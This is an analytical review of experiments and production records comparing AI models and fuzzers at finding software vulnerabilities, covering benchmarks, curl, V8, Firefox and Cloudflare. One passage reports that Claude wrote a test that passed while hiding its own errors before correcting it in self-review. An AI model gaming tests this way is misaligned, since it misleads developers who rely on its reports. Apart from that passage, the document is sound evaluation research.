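Wu and colleagues compared gpt-5-mini with three stronger models. One run of gpt-5-mini covered 78% of the places that GPT-5.5 reported, 78% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 72% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. It also covered only 79% of the places reported in another gpt-5-mini run, so most of the apparent difference between these models was chance. Ten runs of gpt-5-mini covered 97 to 99% of each stronger model's findings, and each stronger model had at most four unique findings. However, these reports were unconfirmed, and mistakes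 that the models share would also raise the agreement.

Another way to reduce the effect of chance is to credit a model only with bugs it finds repeatedly. *PBT-Bench* (2026), in which models write tests to expose 365 planted bugs, counts a bug as covered if a model finds it in at least two of three runs with the same prompt. Sonnet 4.6 covered 347 bugs across two prompts. Three weaker models added 16 more, including nine from Step 3.5 Flash. The newer Opus 4.8 added none to the combined set. *PBT-Bench* chose the most useful additional models after seeing all the results, so some of the 16 may be due to luck.

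### The fair test

A test of whether mixing models is worthwhile should give one model and a mixture the same number of runs or the same budget. It should also use the same harness for both, because the harness affects how much repeated runs differ. Wu and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Codex security scanner ten times on Pillow, and its runs had much less in common than those of their own system.

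The single model should be the best one available. *The Interaction Tax* (2026), which tested teams of models on general problems, includes a task where a mixed team did better even though the scores varied mostly from attempt to attempt. The team did better because it included Gemini, which averaged 0.61 on the task to Claude's 0.21. Such a team may still be worse than running the better model repeatedly.

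Most of the published comparisons don't meet this standard. Echo ran each model once per project, so it had no baseline. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* tests models on 231 known findings in a secret codebase, and its best run found 30.7% of them. It publishes only the median of three runs, so readers can't tell what the three found together.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers work at AISLE, whose own system discovered the 95 flaws in the test, all listed in the CVE catalogue. Ten inexpensive models each scanned the files containing the flaws four times. One pass found 68% of the flaws that a model found in four. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes, while one pass from each of the four best models together found 68 on average.

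With equal numbers of passes, a mixture can find more flaws than Luna alone only if another model is better than Luna at finding some of them, so this result is evidence of uneven ability. The result was almost identical whether or not the models also received a generated summary of the code. But a lead of three flaws out of 95 could easily be luck. Simecek and colleagues also chose the four models after seeing the results, and they call the analysis exploratory. They tested no large models, so the result can't show whether a small model adds anything to a large one.

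The table shows this result alongside other comparisons that can be made from the published data. The Pillow figures are unconfirmed reports, and the figure for the mixed pair is calculated from the 78% above.

| Code | Equal in | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE's 95 flaws | Runs | Luna four times: 65 | Four models once each: 68 |
| Pillow | Runs | gpt-5-mini twice: 166 | gpt-5-mini and GPT-5.5 once each: 162 |
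| AISLE's 95 flaws | Money, at most | Luna four times, $128: 65 | Three cheaper models, 12 passes, $66: 70 |
| Pillow | Money, roughly | GPT-5.5 once, $900: 127 | gpt-5-mini five times, $805: 208 |
| Conduit | Money, at most | GLM-5.3 once, $105: 121 | Luna twice, $23: 130 |

In all three comparisons by cost, several cheap runs found more flaws than a smaller number of expensive runs. This supports repeating a cheap model, but it is little evidence on whether mixing models helps. The Pillow and Conduit rows don't include a mixture. On AISLE's flaws, the three cheaper models had 12 passes in total against Luna's four, and Simecek and colleagues don't report what 12 passes of one cheap model would have found. DeepSeek V4 Flash alone found 62 flaws in four passes.

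Cost comparisons also go out of date quickly. Simecek and colleagues paid $1 per million input tokens for Luna in July 2026, but Wu and colleagues list it at $0.20 in August, with an equal cut in the output price. At the lower price, Luna's four passes would have cost about $26, and $66 would have paid for ten.

For Conduit, two runs of GLM-5.3 found 160 vulnerabilities in total. A single run finds 121 on average with GLM-5.3 and 105.5 with Luna, so one run of each would find more than 160 only if they shared fewer than 67. Two runs of GLM-5.3 shared 82, and two runs of Luna shared 81. The overlap between the two models could plausibly be below 67, but Galea Curmi and Wilde don't publish it.

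The two comparisons with equal runs had slightly different results, perhaps because the tasks differed. On Pillow, fixed rules had already selected the code to check and the kind of flaw to look for. On AISLE's flaws, the models had to identify suspicious code in whole files. Semgrep's tests fit this explanation, since Opus and Qwen picked out different functions from long files but did almost equally well when given only the faulty function. If this explanation is right, a second model is most likely to be better than a second run of the same model when the models have to choose where to look.

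## Experiments that change the prompt, the context or the method

Comparing two models can't show why they find different bugs, because the models differ in many ways at once. An experiment can get closer to the cause by keeping the model and the code the same and changing something else, such as the instructions. If that changes which bugs the model finds, the same factor may explain why two models find different bugs, even if neither has an ability that the other lacks.

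### Four ways of looking for logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares methods of searching for logic bugs. A logic bug makes a program break one of its invariants, the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automated tools detect. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, gives an example from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned a negative number, and the program carried on running.

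Anthropic's team used 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite, the compression tools zstd and brotli, and the image library image-png. Each method had three runs on each bug. In one version of the test, the researchers told the model, Mythos 5, which rule the code broke. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, gives the results:

| Method | How it works | Bugs found, out of 21 |
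|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | The model argues step by step that the code always obeys the rule, and a step that fails points to a bug | 21 |
| Code review | The model reads the code as an agent and looks for flaws | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | A tool treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead down each path through the program | 13 |
| Fuzzing | A tool runs the program on huge numbers of random inputs, and the model supplies checks that detect a broken rule | 1 |

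The two best methods are also the simplest, since they only need a model that can read code. Fuzzing probably did badly because a check can detect a bug only when some input breaks the rule being checked, and many logic bugs appear only under an unusual combination of circumstances. A model reading the code can find the mistake without that input.

When the researchers didn't reveal the rule, code review found 11 of the bugs and proofs found 8. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise almost all of these bugs, but often didn't check the right rule without being told it. Similarly, in the nine-bug test on the blog "I've done some things", models identified more bugs with a hint than without one. In the Mythos 5 test, revealing the rule may also have indicated which part of the code to read, so the test can't separate the effects of these two kinds of information.

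Removing the hint hurt proofs more than code review, presumably because a proof needs a statement to prove, while a reviewer can start from anything that looks odd. Without the hint, the two methods together found between 11 and 19 bugs, depending on how many both found. If the overlap was small, changing the method would find about as many additional bugs as changing the model often does.

A model that has to guess the rule can also guess wrong. Maaz and colleagues had Claude infer rules from function names, comments and documentation, and then write tests for them. Claude reported that a date library sometimes put Easter on a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function was using a different calendar. The researchers selected 50 of the 984 reports and judged 56% of those 50 to be valid.

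#### Older and newer models

Without the hint, Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Sonnet 4.5 is older as well as lower-tier, so its gap from the other two doesn't show how much size matters. The totals are consistent with each model finding every bug the weaker ones found, but Opus 5.5 could also have found up to six bugs that Mythos 5.2 missed. Antipov adds that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, which may exaggerate their lead.

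Memory is a less likely explanation for some of the other results. In the same old versions of the software, the models found 316 bugs that weren't among the 21. Developers had already fixed or knew about 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127.

#### New bugs

Both leading methods also found serious flaws in current software. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that code review found a flaw in macOS and another in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. The macOS flaw, in a helper program with full administrator rights, let any local user change who owned system files. Apple has fixed it and attributed it to a race condition, a mistake in which the result depends on the timing of events.

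Proofs exposed more than 100 errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs, called eBPF programs, are safe to run. In one error, the checker treated a certain pointer as never being zero, and wrongly did so even in a comparison that used only 32 bits. The error dated from 2020 and could have let a local user gain extra privileges.

Anthropic asked Claude to prove the main guarantee of the Rust programming language, that ordinary code can't access invalid memory, and Claude found several dozen exceptions. One was a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. The compiler had wrongly accepted it since 2019. Anthropic classes these exceptions as bugs, not as vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, isn't a Rust expert, so he asked developers who knew the language to check that example before he reported it. Other candidates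 haven't yet been checked this way.

The eBPF checker and the Rust compiler each have a clear rule to prove, namely that they never accept an unsafe program. This fits the result of the test on old bugs, where proofs did best when the model knew the rule. It doesn't show that code review would have missed the same errors.

Computer-checked proofs can also expose bugs. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) cite an Anthropic engineer who had Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into formal languages, which led to 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They warn, though their own firm does formal verification, that a proof covers only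 its own description of the program. For example, Category Labs' proof about payments on a blockchain first covered only a model of the balance checks, and the company later had to prove that the real code matched the model.

### Changing the prompt and the context on Conduit

Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran an experiment on Conduit that changed only what the models were shown while looking for bugs. They tested four models: GPT-5.5, which they class as a frontier model (one of the most capable available), the strong but cheap Composer-2.5, the mid-tier GLM-5.1 and the small Gemma 4. They ran each model twice under each of eight conditions.

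The minimal prompt was a few sentences asking for security vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt was the long one from the 24-model comparison. The other six conditions added facts to it that programs had extracted from the code, such as a call graph, which shows which functions call which others. Two different tools, Trailmark and CodeQL, produced the call graphs. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run:

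| Condition | Gemma 4 | GLM-5.1 | Composer-2.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 13 | 30.5 | 72.5 | 80 |
| Engineered prompt | 21 | 71.5 | 91.5 | 86.5 |
| Engineered, plus: | | | | |
| CodeQL call graph and hints about risky data | 25.5 | 42 | 87 | 80 |
| Trailmark call graph and the same kind of hints | 23 | 40.5 | 73.5 | 91 |
| Small call graph and a tool for querying the rest | 17 | 35 | 71 | 77.5 |
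| Hints only | 18 | 35.5 | 67 | 86 |
| Documentation and settings files | 17.5 | 31.5 | 69 | 84 |
| Trailmark call graph, hints, documentation and settings | 22.5 | 32 | 77.5 | 83.5 |

For their main result, Galea Curmi and Wilde compared the minimal prompt with the engineered prompt plus the CodeQL context, weighting each vulnerability from 2 for low severity to 5 for critical. On this measure, Gemma improved by 86%, GLM by 36%, Composer by 20% and GPT-5.5 by 2%, so stronger models gained less.

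That comparison changes both the prompt and the context. The engineered prompt alone raised the number of vulnerabilities found by 62% for Gemma, 134% for GLM, 26% for Composer and 8% for GPT-5.5, so the weakest model didn't gain the most. Adding the CodeQL context to the engineered prompt helped Gemma, but the other three models found fewer vulnerabilities with it, as Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge.

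The percentages also overstate how concentrated the gain was in the smallest model. Between the two conditions in the headline, Gemma gained 12.5 vulnerabilities per run, GLM 11.5 and Composer 14.5. Even with its best context, Gemma found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as GPT-5.5 did with the minimal prompt.

Another possible problem is that the runs with and without context may not have been done under the same conditions. Galea Curmi and Wilde took the runs with the engineered prompt alone from their earlier comparison. A GLM run cost $71 with that prompt alone, but only $13 to $24 when the prompt also included context. Composer's cost fell from $20 to between $5 and $7. Adding text to a prompt shouldn't make a run that much cheaper unless the model did far less work or something else had changed. I would therefore not conclude that the context itself harmed GLM and Composer.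 GPT-5.5's costs stayed about the same, and so did Gemma's except with the query tool, which roughly tripled them. Apart from Gemma with the query tool, the comparisons for these two models are more reliable, but the differences in what they found are small.

Chance variation between runs was also large. With the combined context in the last row, GPT-5.5 found 98 vulnerabilities in one run and 69 in the other. The 6.5 fewer vulnerabilities it found with the CodeQL context could easily be due to chance.

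The evidence that a good general prompt helps is more convincing, since all four models did better with it than with the minimal prompt. The prompt also changed how the models compared. GLM found 38% as many vulnerabilities as GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt and 83% as many with the engineered one. Composer was behind GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt and ahead of it with the engineered one, though neither gap is large. A comparison that uses only one prompt may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the models.

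GPT-5.5's small gain fits Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities without special tools or prompts. Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that weaker models don't work out the connections between functions unaided, while a strong model gets a longer prompt with little new information. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

#### Different context, different bugs

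Context can change which bugs a model finds even when the total stays the same. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that models given call graphs found fewer cases of secrets written to logs and more cases of the gateway contacting the wrong host, but they don't give counts, so the size of the change is unknown. The change makes sense because a model can spot a secret in a log by reading one line, but usually has to follow an address through several functions to find that the gateway contacts the wrong host.

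The tool used to draw the call graph also mattered. Of all the facts that Trailmark and CodeQL put into the prompts, only 28% came from both tools. GPT-5.5 did best with Trailmark's version, and the other three models did better with CodeQL's. With two runs each, some of that difference is probably chance.

The condition with a query tool gives clearer evidence that models use the same harness differently. GPT-5.5 used the tool in all 70 batches of files where it was available, GLM in 55 of 70, and Gemma in only 6 of 64. Gemma mostly ignored the tool or called it incorrectly, so in practice its runs were hardly the same experiment as the other models' runs. Using the tool didn't guarantee a better result, since GPT-5.5 found 77.5 vulnerabilities with it and 91 when the harness supplied Trailmark's call graph in advance.

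#### A test on other software

Galea Curmi and Wilde then tried the CodeQL context on 21 cases from CyberGym, a collection of known vulnerabilities in real C and C++ programs. The models received the faulty file without a description of the flaw:

| Model | Without the added context | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Composer-2.5 | 17 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 15 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 5 |

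All four models improved, which is mild evidence that the context can help on other code. But gains of one or two cases could be luck, and these vulnerabilities were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The pattern from Conduit, in which the frontier model gained almost nothing and the smallest gained most, doesn't appear here, since GPT-5.5 and Gemma each gained one case.

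### Bugs that models find and then discard

Galea Curmi and Wilde also examined the findings that 12 of the models had dropped when they reviewed their own work on Conduit. Of 1,232 findings that the models had explicitly rejected, more than half (680) were real, 541 were false and 11 remained uncertain.

The loss was smaller than this suggests, because models often rejected one report of a defect and kept another of the same defect. Counting each defect once per run, the models kept 3,979 real defects and lost 455, about 10% of the real defects they had found.

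Sixty-five confirmed defects appeared in none of the 48 runs' final reports. For 27 of them, at least one model had found the defect and then rejected it.

Models differed greatly in how much they discarded, so their totals partly reflect how strict they were with themselves. The last column estimates how many real defects, including ordinary bugs, each model had found per run before its own review:

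| Model | Real defects in the final reports, per run | Share kept on self-review | Estimated number before self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 312 | 87% | 358 |
| Opus 5 | 214 | 93% | 230 |
| Kimi K3 | 212 | 97% | 219 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 197 | 82% | 241 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 169 | 98% | 172 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (later version) | 84 | 77% | 109 |

Qwen finished behind Opus 5 and Kimi K3 but had apparently found more real defects than either before the review. The gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so this doesn't prove that Qwen is better at finding defects. It does show that a smaller model can look worse because it rejects real defects it had already found.

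The review instructions may have encouraged this by telling the models that they tend to see bugs that aren't there, and that a finding is probably false if they can't construct a concrete attack. This advice is reasonable for reducing false alarms, though it penalises a model that can recognise a flaw but not work out how to exploit it.

Self-review can also recover bugs if the model can change its work, whereas the review on Conduit could only remove findings. In one of Maaz and colleagues' runs, Claude had written a test that passed but hid its own errors. Claude corrected the test during self-review and found a bug. Maaz and colleagues saw noticeably better self-review in Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 than in the older Sonnet 4.

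### What makes models find different bugs

To explain a difference between two models, a cause has to affect which bugs a model reports, and it has to affect the two models differently. Chance is the exception, since it can make even identical models disagree. The table sets out the best evidence for each of the likely causes:

| Possible cause | Best evidence | How strong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Two runs of GLM-5.3 on the same code shared only about half of their finds | Direct |
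| Where the model looks | Opus and Qwen picked out different functions from whole files, but did almost equally well when they saw only the faulty function | Direct |
| Reporting threshold | Models kept between 77% and 98% of their real finds on self-review | Direct |
| Arguing that faulty code is safe | When gpt-5-mini reported a place in only one of two runs, it had nearly always called it safe in the other | Direct for one model, weak for differences between models |
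| Fit with the harness | GPT-5.5 always used the query tool and Gemma hardly ever did | Direct |
| When the model stops | GLM-5.1 found more when its runs cost more | Indirect |
| Training data | Newer models remember some old bugs | Indirect |
| Refusals | None in these experiments | Conjecture |

Most of the causes with direct evidence have little to do with whether a model can understand a bug. A better harness could reduce several of them by choosing which code the model sees, running the model again or setting a common standard for reports. Some of the unevenness between models may therefore disappear as harnesses improve.

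It is often hard to tell which cause explains the result for a particular bug. GPT-5.6 Sol may have missed the archive bug in Echo's scan because it focused on other code, because it didn't know the rule that the code broke, or by chance. Anthropic's test suggests that knowing the rule matters a lot, since Mythos 5 nearly doubled its code review score when it had the rule. But the test changed the hint for only one model, so it doesn't show that different models think of different rules.

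Reporting thresholds also help explain GLM-5.1's large gain from the engineered prompt. The share of its reports that were false or unresolved rose from 13% to 28%, and the number of reports that survived its own review rose from about 35 to about 100. GLM probably searched more thoroughly and also lowered its threshold for reporting. The other three models became more precise with the same prompt, so the prompt didn't simply lower every model's threshold.

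It is easy to find confident but mistaken arguments in the models' answers that code is safe. Qwen3 32B, for example, called the faulty OpenBSD code robust. It is harder to tell whether such an argument caused the model to miss the bug. A model may miss a flaw and then write a justification, or it may identify the flaw and then reject it after further reasoning. The second happened on Conduit, where the models wrote down bugs and then rejected them.

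Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that weaker models stop too early when the prompt is minimal, giving short, shallow reviews. GLM's runs cost five times as much with the engineered prompt and found more than twice as many vulnerabilities, which is consistent with this. However, those costs include self-review, which becomes more expensive when there are more findings to check. A better test would keep the prompt the same and vary only how long the model must search.

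Differences in training data could plausibly explain why one model is better than another at finding a certain kind of flaw. So far the evidence concerns memory of particular old bugs, which can distort a benchmark but can't explain which models find new ones. Testing the broader explanation would require knowing what each model was trained on, which only the makers know for most commercial models.

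Refusals could matter because many companies train their models to decline some security work, and a scan that counts only findings would record a refusal as a miss. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team describes GLM-5.3, which found the most vulnerabilities on Conduit, as having no meaningful safeguards against misuse. The lack of safeguards may have helped it, but Galea Curmi and Wilde give no figures for refusals. Counting refusals would be easy, and would show whether a model that seems unable to find some kind of bug had declined to look for it.

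## Bug-finding systems in everyday use

Companies and open-source projects now run AI bug finders as part of normal maintenance. Their records have an advantage over most experiments so far because the software's maintainers decide whether each reported bug is real and then fix it. But the fixes also make it hard to tell whether two tools have different strengths, because a tool that scans in August can't find the bugs fixed since another tool scanned in May.

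### A fuzzer and an AI agent on Chrome

Google runs two automatic bug finders on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates small JavaScript programs and runs them in V8 until V8 fails. Big Sleep is an AI agent that reviews changes to the code and writes a test case for each bug it finds. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared their results from April to September 2026 for Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities.

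The comparison between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli is fairer than most that use production records. Both systems look for bugs in newly added code and report them through ClusterFuzz, a service that sorts crashes and files them in Chrome's bug tracker. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a change within a few hours, while Big Sleep runs once a day.

The winner depends on which reports count:

| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
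|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports marked as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerability reports that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads in the first row partly because it initially reported many problems with V8's configuration and how V8's parts fit together. In one case, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. Problems like this are real but have little effect on security, so Groß excluded them by counting only vulnerabilities.

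That puts Fuzzilli far ahead, but many of its reports describe the same bugs. ClusterFuzz recognises duplicates by comparing which functions were running when the program crashed, so it can miss them when one bug crashes a program in slightly different places. On 11 May, for example, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report, assigned it to an engineer, and closed it later the same day because the test case had stopped failing. No developer had touched the report, so someone had most likely fixed the same bug under another one.

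Groß therefore counted only reports that led to at least one fix, and calls the result, 45 to 37, roughly a tie. If the two systems were equally productive, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than four times in ten. Groß didn't compare the cost per bug, because Google hasn't tuned either system to keep that cost down.

The last row also undercounts the bugs each system can find. If both systems report the same bug and someone marks one report as a duplicate, only the other report counts. So 37 and 45 are closer to the number of bugs credited to each system than to the number each could find.

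### The order effect

When one tool's finds get fixed before another tool scans the code, the second tool can only get credit for what the first left behind. Two identical tools can then look very different. Suppose that a program has 100 bugs and that the tools' chances of finding them spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as in one of the earlier examples. The table shows the average results if both tools scan the same version, and if developers fix everything the first tool finds before the second one starts:

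| | Both scan the same version | Second tool scans after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| First tool finds | 50 | 50 |
| Second tool finds | 50 | 17 |
| Found by both | 33 | 0 |
| Overlap | 50% | 0% |
| Found in total | 67 | 67 |

The two tools are identical, but the second column makes them look different. They seem to complement each other perfectly because they found none of the same bugs, and the second tool looks much weaker because the bugs still in the code are mostly hard ones. Running the first tool again would also have found 17 bugs on average.

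#### Why V8 has two overlap figures

The order effect probably explains much of the gap between Groß's two figures for overlap. In the bug tracker, 25% of the bugs overlapped. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap, and so also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, in which the overlap was about 60%.

In production, Fuzzilli and Big Sleep both look for bugs in new code. If developers fix a bug soon after one system reports it, the other may never have a chance to find it. If the 60% and 25% figures measured overlap in the same set of bugs, the tracker would have had to miss nearly six in ten of the shared bugs to produce the lower figure. It may have failed to match some of them because two reports of the same bug can look different.

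The tracker records the bugs that both systems found, while the experiments estimate what both could find, so the experimental figure should be higher even without a race. The 60% could also be too high if the training data for the model behind Big Sleep included information about some of the older bugs.

Even at 60%, a large share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two methods, and Groß recommends using both. This agrees with Littlewood and colleagues' result for reading and testing code.

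The configuration problems are the clearest example of bugs that suit a system that can read code. A setting that the program should have blocked may not make it crash, and without a crash a fuzzer has nothing to detect. Fuzzing also found only one of the 21 logic bugs in Anthropic's test. But a fuzzer can find bugs that nobody suspected, so it plausibly does best on failures caused by odd combinations of features, which a system reading the code would have no particular reason to check.

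These results are good evidence that an AI agent and a fuzzer complement each other, but much weaker evidence that two AI models would, because both models read the code and may well find more of the same bugs.

### curl, scanned again and again

The data-transfer tool curl shows the order effect over a longer period. It is small, at about 176,000 lines of code, but it runs on billions of devices and many people have checked it for security flaws. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos in May. Over the previous eight to ten months, three other AI tools, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

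Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team agreed with one, which it rated as low severity. Of the other four, three described documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false reports.

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had, and concluded that the hype around it was mainly marketing. But Stenberg also noted that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find. The result is a poor measure of how Mythos compares with those tools, because nobody ran it on the code from before the bugs they found were fixed.

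Curl also still had many vulnerabilities left. According to AISLE (2026), Stenberg's post prompted a wave of research, and a later release of curl fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, six of which AISLE had found. Stenberg reports in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November.

The scans with published results since May are:

| Month in 2026 | Tool | Reported as vulnerabilities | Confirmed by curl |
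|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos | 5 | 1 |
| August | Mythos, OpenAI's Codex Security and ZeroPath | 0 | 0 |
| August | AISLE's system | 29 | at least 6 |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

All the confirmed vulnerabilities in the table were low severity. The two August rows come from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws and that the list from Codex Security was empty. AISLE then scanned curl and sent 29 reports. Within days, curl's security team accepted six as vulnerabilities, including errors in how curl reuses connections and handles cookies.

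Fort sums this up as six to zero. That score is misleading because the count starts after the bugs the other tools found earlier had been fixed. Codex Security had contributed to the hundreds of fixes before May, which may be partly why it reported nothing in August. If AISLE had scanned until it found nothing more and Mythos had scanned next, the score might have favoured Mythos.

But the August result is better evidence of complementarity than most production records, because it comes close to comparing a run of a different tool with another run of the same one, which is the comparison the theory requires. On curl, the latest runs of three tools had added nothing, while a run of a fourth, AISLE, added six vulnerabilities. AISLE was at a disadvantage because the easier bugs were already gone. Stenberg had also published the other tools' results before AISLE reported anything, so nobody could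 have chosen them afterwards to make AISLE look good.

The main weakness is that Fort doesn't say how much AISLE spent or how many runs it made. One very thorough search may find bugs that several quick ones miss, even with the same model. Fort also doesn't name the models behind AISLE's system, so the result compares whole products and shows nothing about smaller and larger models. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that AISLE was doing the same there, but gave no figures.

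#### What Anthropic's scanner found later

In November, Anthropic's tools found more flaws in curl. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic offers to important open-source projects. The curl team accepted five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and the proposed fix for the remaining one would have created the flaw it described.

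So 41 of the 45 reports described something wrong in the code, about ten weeks after Mythos had apparently found all it could. OSS Scanner may use a different model, though Anthropic doesn't say which, or it may search more thoroughly than the tools Stenberg had in August. Some of the bugs may also have been new, since the project merged more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks that autumn.

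Stenberg's team had also been raising its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and it now classes more of the unlikely ones as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities in May. A project's monthly count of confirmed vulnerabilities can therefore fall even if its tools are getting better.

These counts also weight trivial and dangerous flaws equally. In October, curl fixed a memory error in its handling of uploads. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) rates the error as high severity and calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. Finding it was arguably worth more than finding all 12 confirmed flaws in the table.

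### Projects where Mythos found many flaws

Mythos found far more in the web browser Firefox. LWN's *Firefox* reports that version 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that expert researchers find bugs fuzzers can't, mostly by reasoning through the source code, and that Mythos was just as capable as the best of them.

Firefox is a much larger program than curl, and Mozilla had started using AI to search it only in February 2026, about two months before the release. Other AI tools had been searching curl for most of a year. These differences could explain the contrast between the two results, so it doesn't show that Mythos is better at finding bugs in browsers. Mozilla compared Mythos with people and fuzzers, so its account doesn't show how many of the 271 flaws a cheaper model would have found.

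A second AI tool can still find many bugs after the first one's findings have been fixed. The maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing other programs, had early access to OpenAI's security service Daybreak and fixed everything it found early in 2026. In the autumn, Anthropic's OSS Scanner still sent 372 reports. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes testing every report without spotting a false one, and concludes that Mythos found far more than OpenAI's tool had.

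That may be right, but the two scans were months apart, and the later one benefited from newer models. Nobody has reported rerunning OpenAI's tool in the autumn. The gap between radare2 and curl is also smaller when measured per line of code. Radare2, which has over a million lines, had at most 37 reports per 100,000 lines, while the 41 real defects in curl come to about 23. Much of the remaining difference may come from how carefully people had already checked the code, since one person maintains radare2 as a hobby.

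#### The rise in published vulnerabilities

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counted the published vulnerabilities of 21 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview, so its results don't rely on one unusual project. The number of vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI points out that spending rose sharply at the same time. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many runs. The organisations didn't run an older model on the same code with the same budget, so we can't tell from the count how much of the rise came from the model's ability and how much from more searching.

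Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain and may lie more in making fewer false reports. This is a fair reading of the published counts, but Epoch AI goes too far when it suggests that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos could have found in curl, because a single scan can't establish that.

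### Companies that use several models

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects and speeds up websites, has used AI to scan its own code on a much larger scale. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that had covered 128 code repositories by June. Cloudflare can swap models in the system, and it reports that each model finds "a different share of the bugs" in the same code.

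This is first-hand testimony from a company that isn't selling the scanner, but it doesn't establish that the models found different bugs, because a different share could just mean a different number. The statement would still be true if one model found 60% of the bugs and another found 40%, all of them among the first model's 60%. Cloudflare probably does mean different bugs, because it warns that a single model tends to look at code the same way each time, which limits how much it finds.

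Cloudflare doesn't publish how many bugs each model found, how many they had in common, or how often it ran each model. Those figures matter because Cloudflare reports that one run of the first and simplest version of its system found only about half of what several runs did. At that rate, two runs of the same model would also find noticeably different bugs.

The post makes one comparison between models, about how they search. When an agent finds something interesting outside its task, it can start a second agent to investigate. Some models almost never did this, while for others these second agents accounted for about a fifth of all tasks. Models in the same harness can therefore examine different code.

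Cloudflare could probably answer the question from its own records. In June, its database held 13,841 findings from 145 repositories. Its software groups reports by root cause and recognises bugs that turn up again. A table of confirmed root causes by model and run would be more informative than any production figures published so far.

Other companies leave out the same details. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. About 30% of the reports were false, but that rate fell once the models had more information about the company's systems. Microsoft found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows with a system that combines large models and smaller ones trained to imitate them. Axios doesn't break down either result by model,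 so readers can't tell whether the smaller models found anything that the larger ones missed.

### Making production records more useful

Production records are the best evidence that AI tools find real bugs in software people use, because developers have accepted the reports and changed the code. The records also include bugs that no benchmark designer would have thought of. But they can't be used to measure a tool's recall, the share of all existing bugs that it finds. Cloudflare declines to estimate how many bugs its system misses, but it tracks whether further runs find new ones, and they keep doing so.

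They also rarely allow a controlled comparison, because the code, the budget and the number of runs usually differ from tool to tool. Projects could solve part of this problem with little effort by giving two tools the same version of the code and collecting both sets of reports before fixing any bugs. Running each tool twice would also show how much its results vary between runs, a baseline that most comparisons lack.

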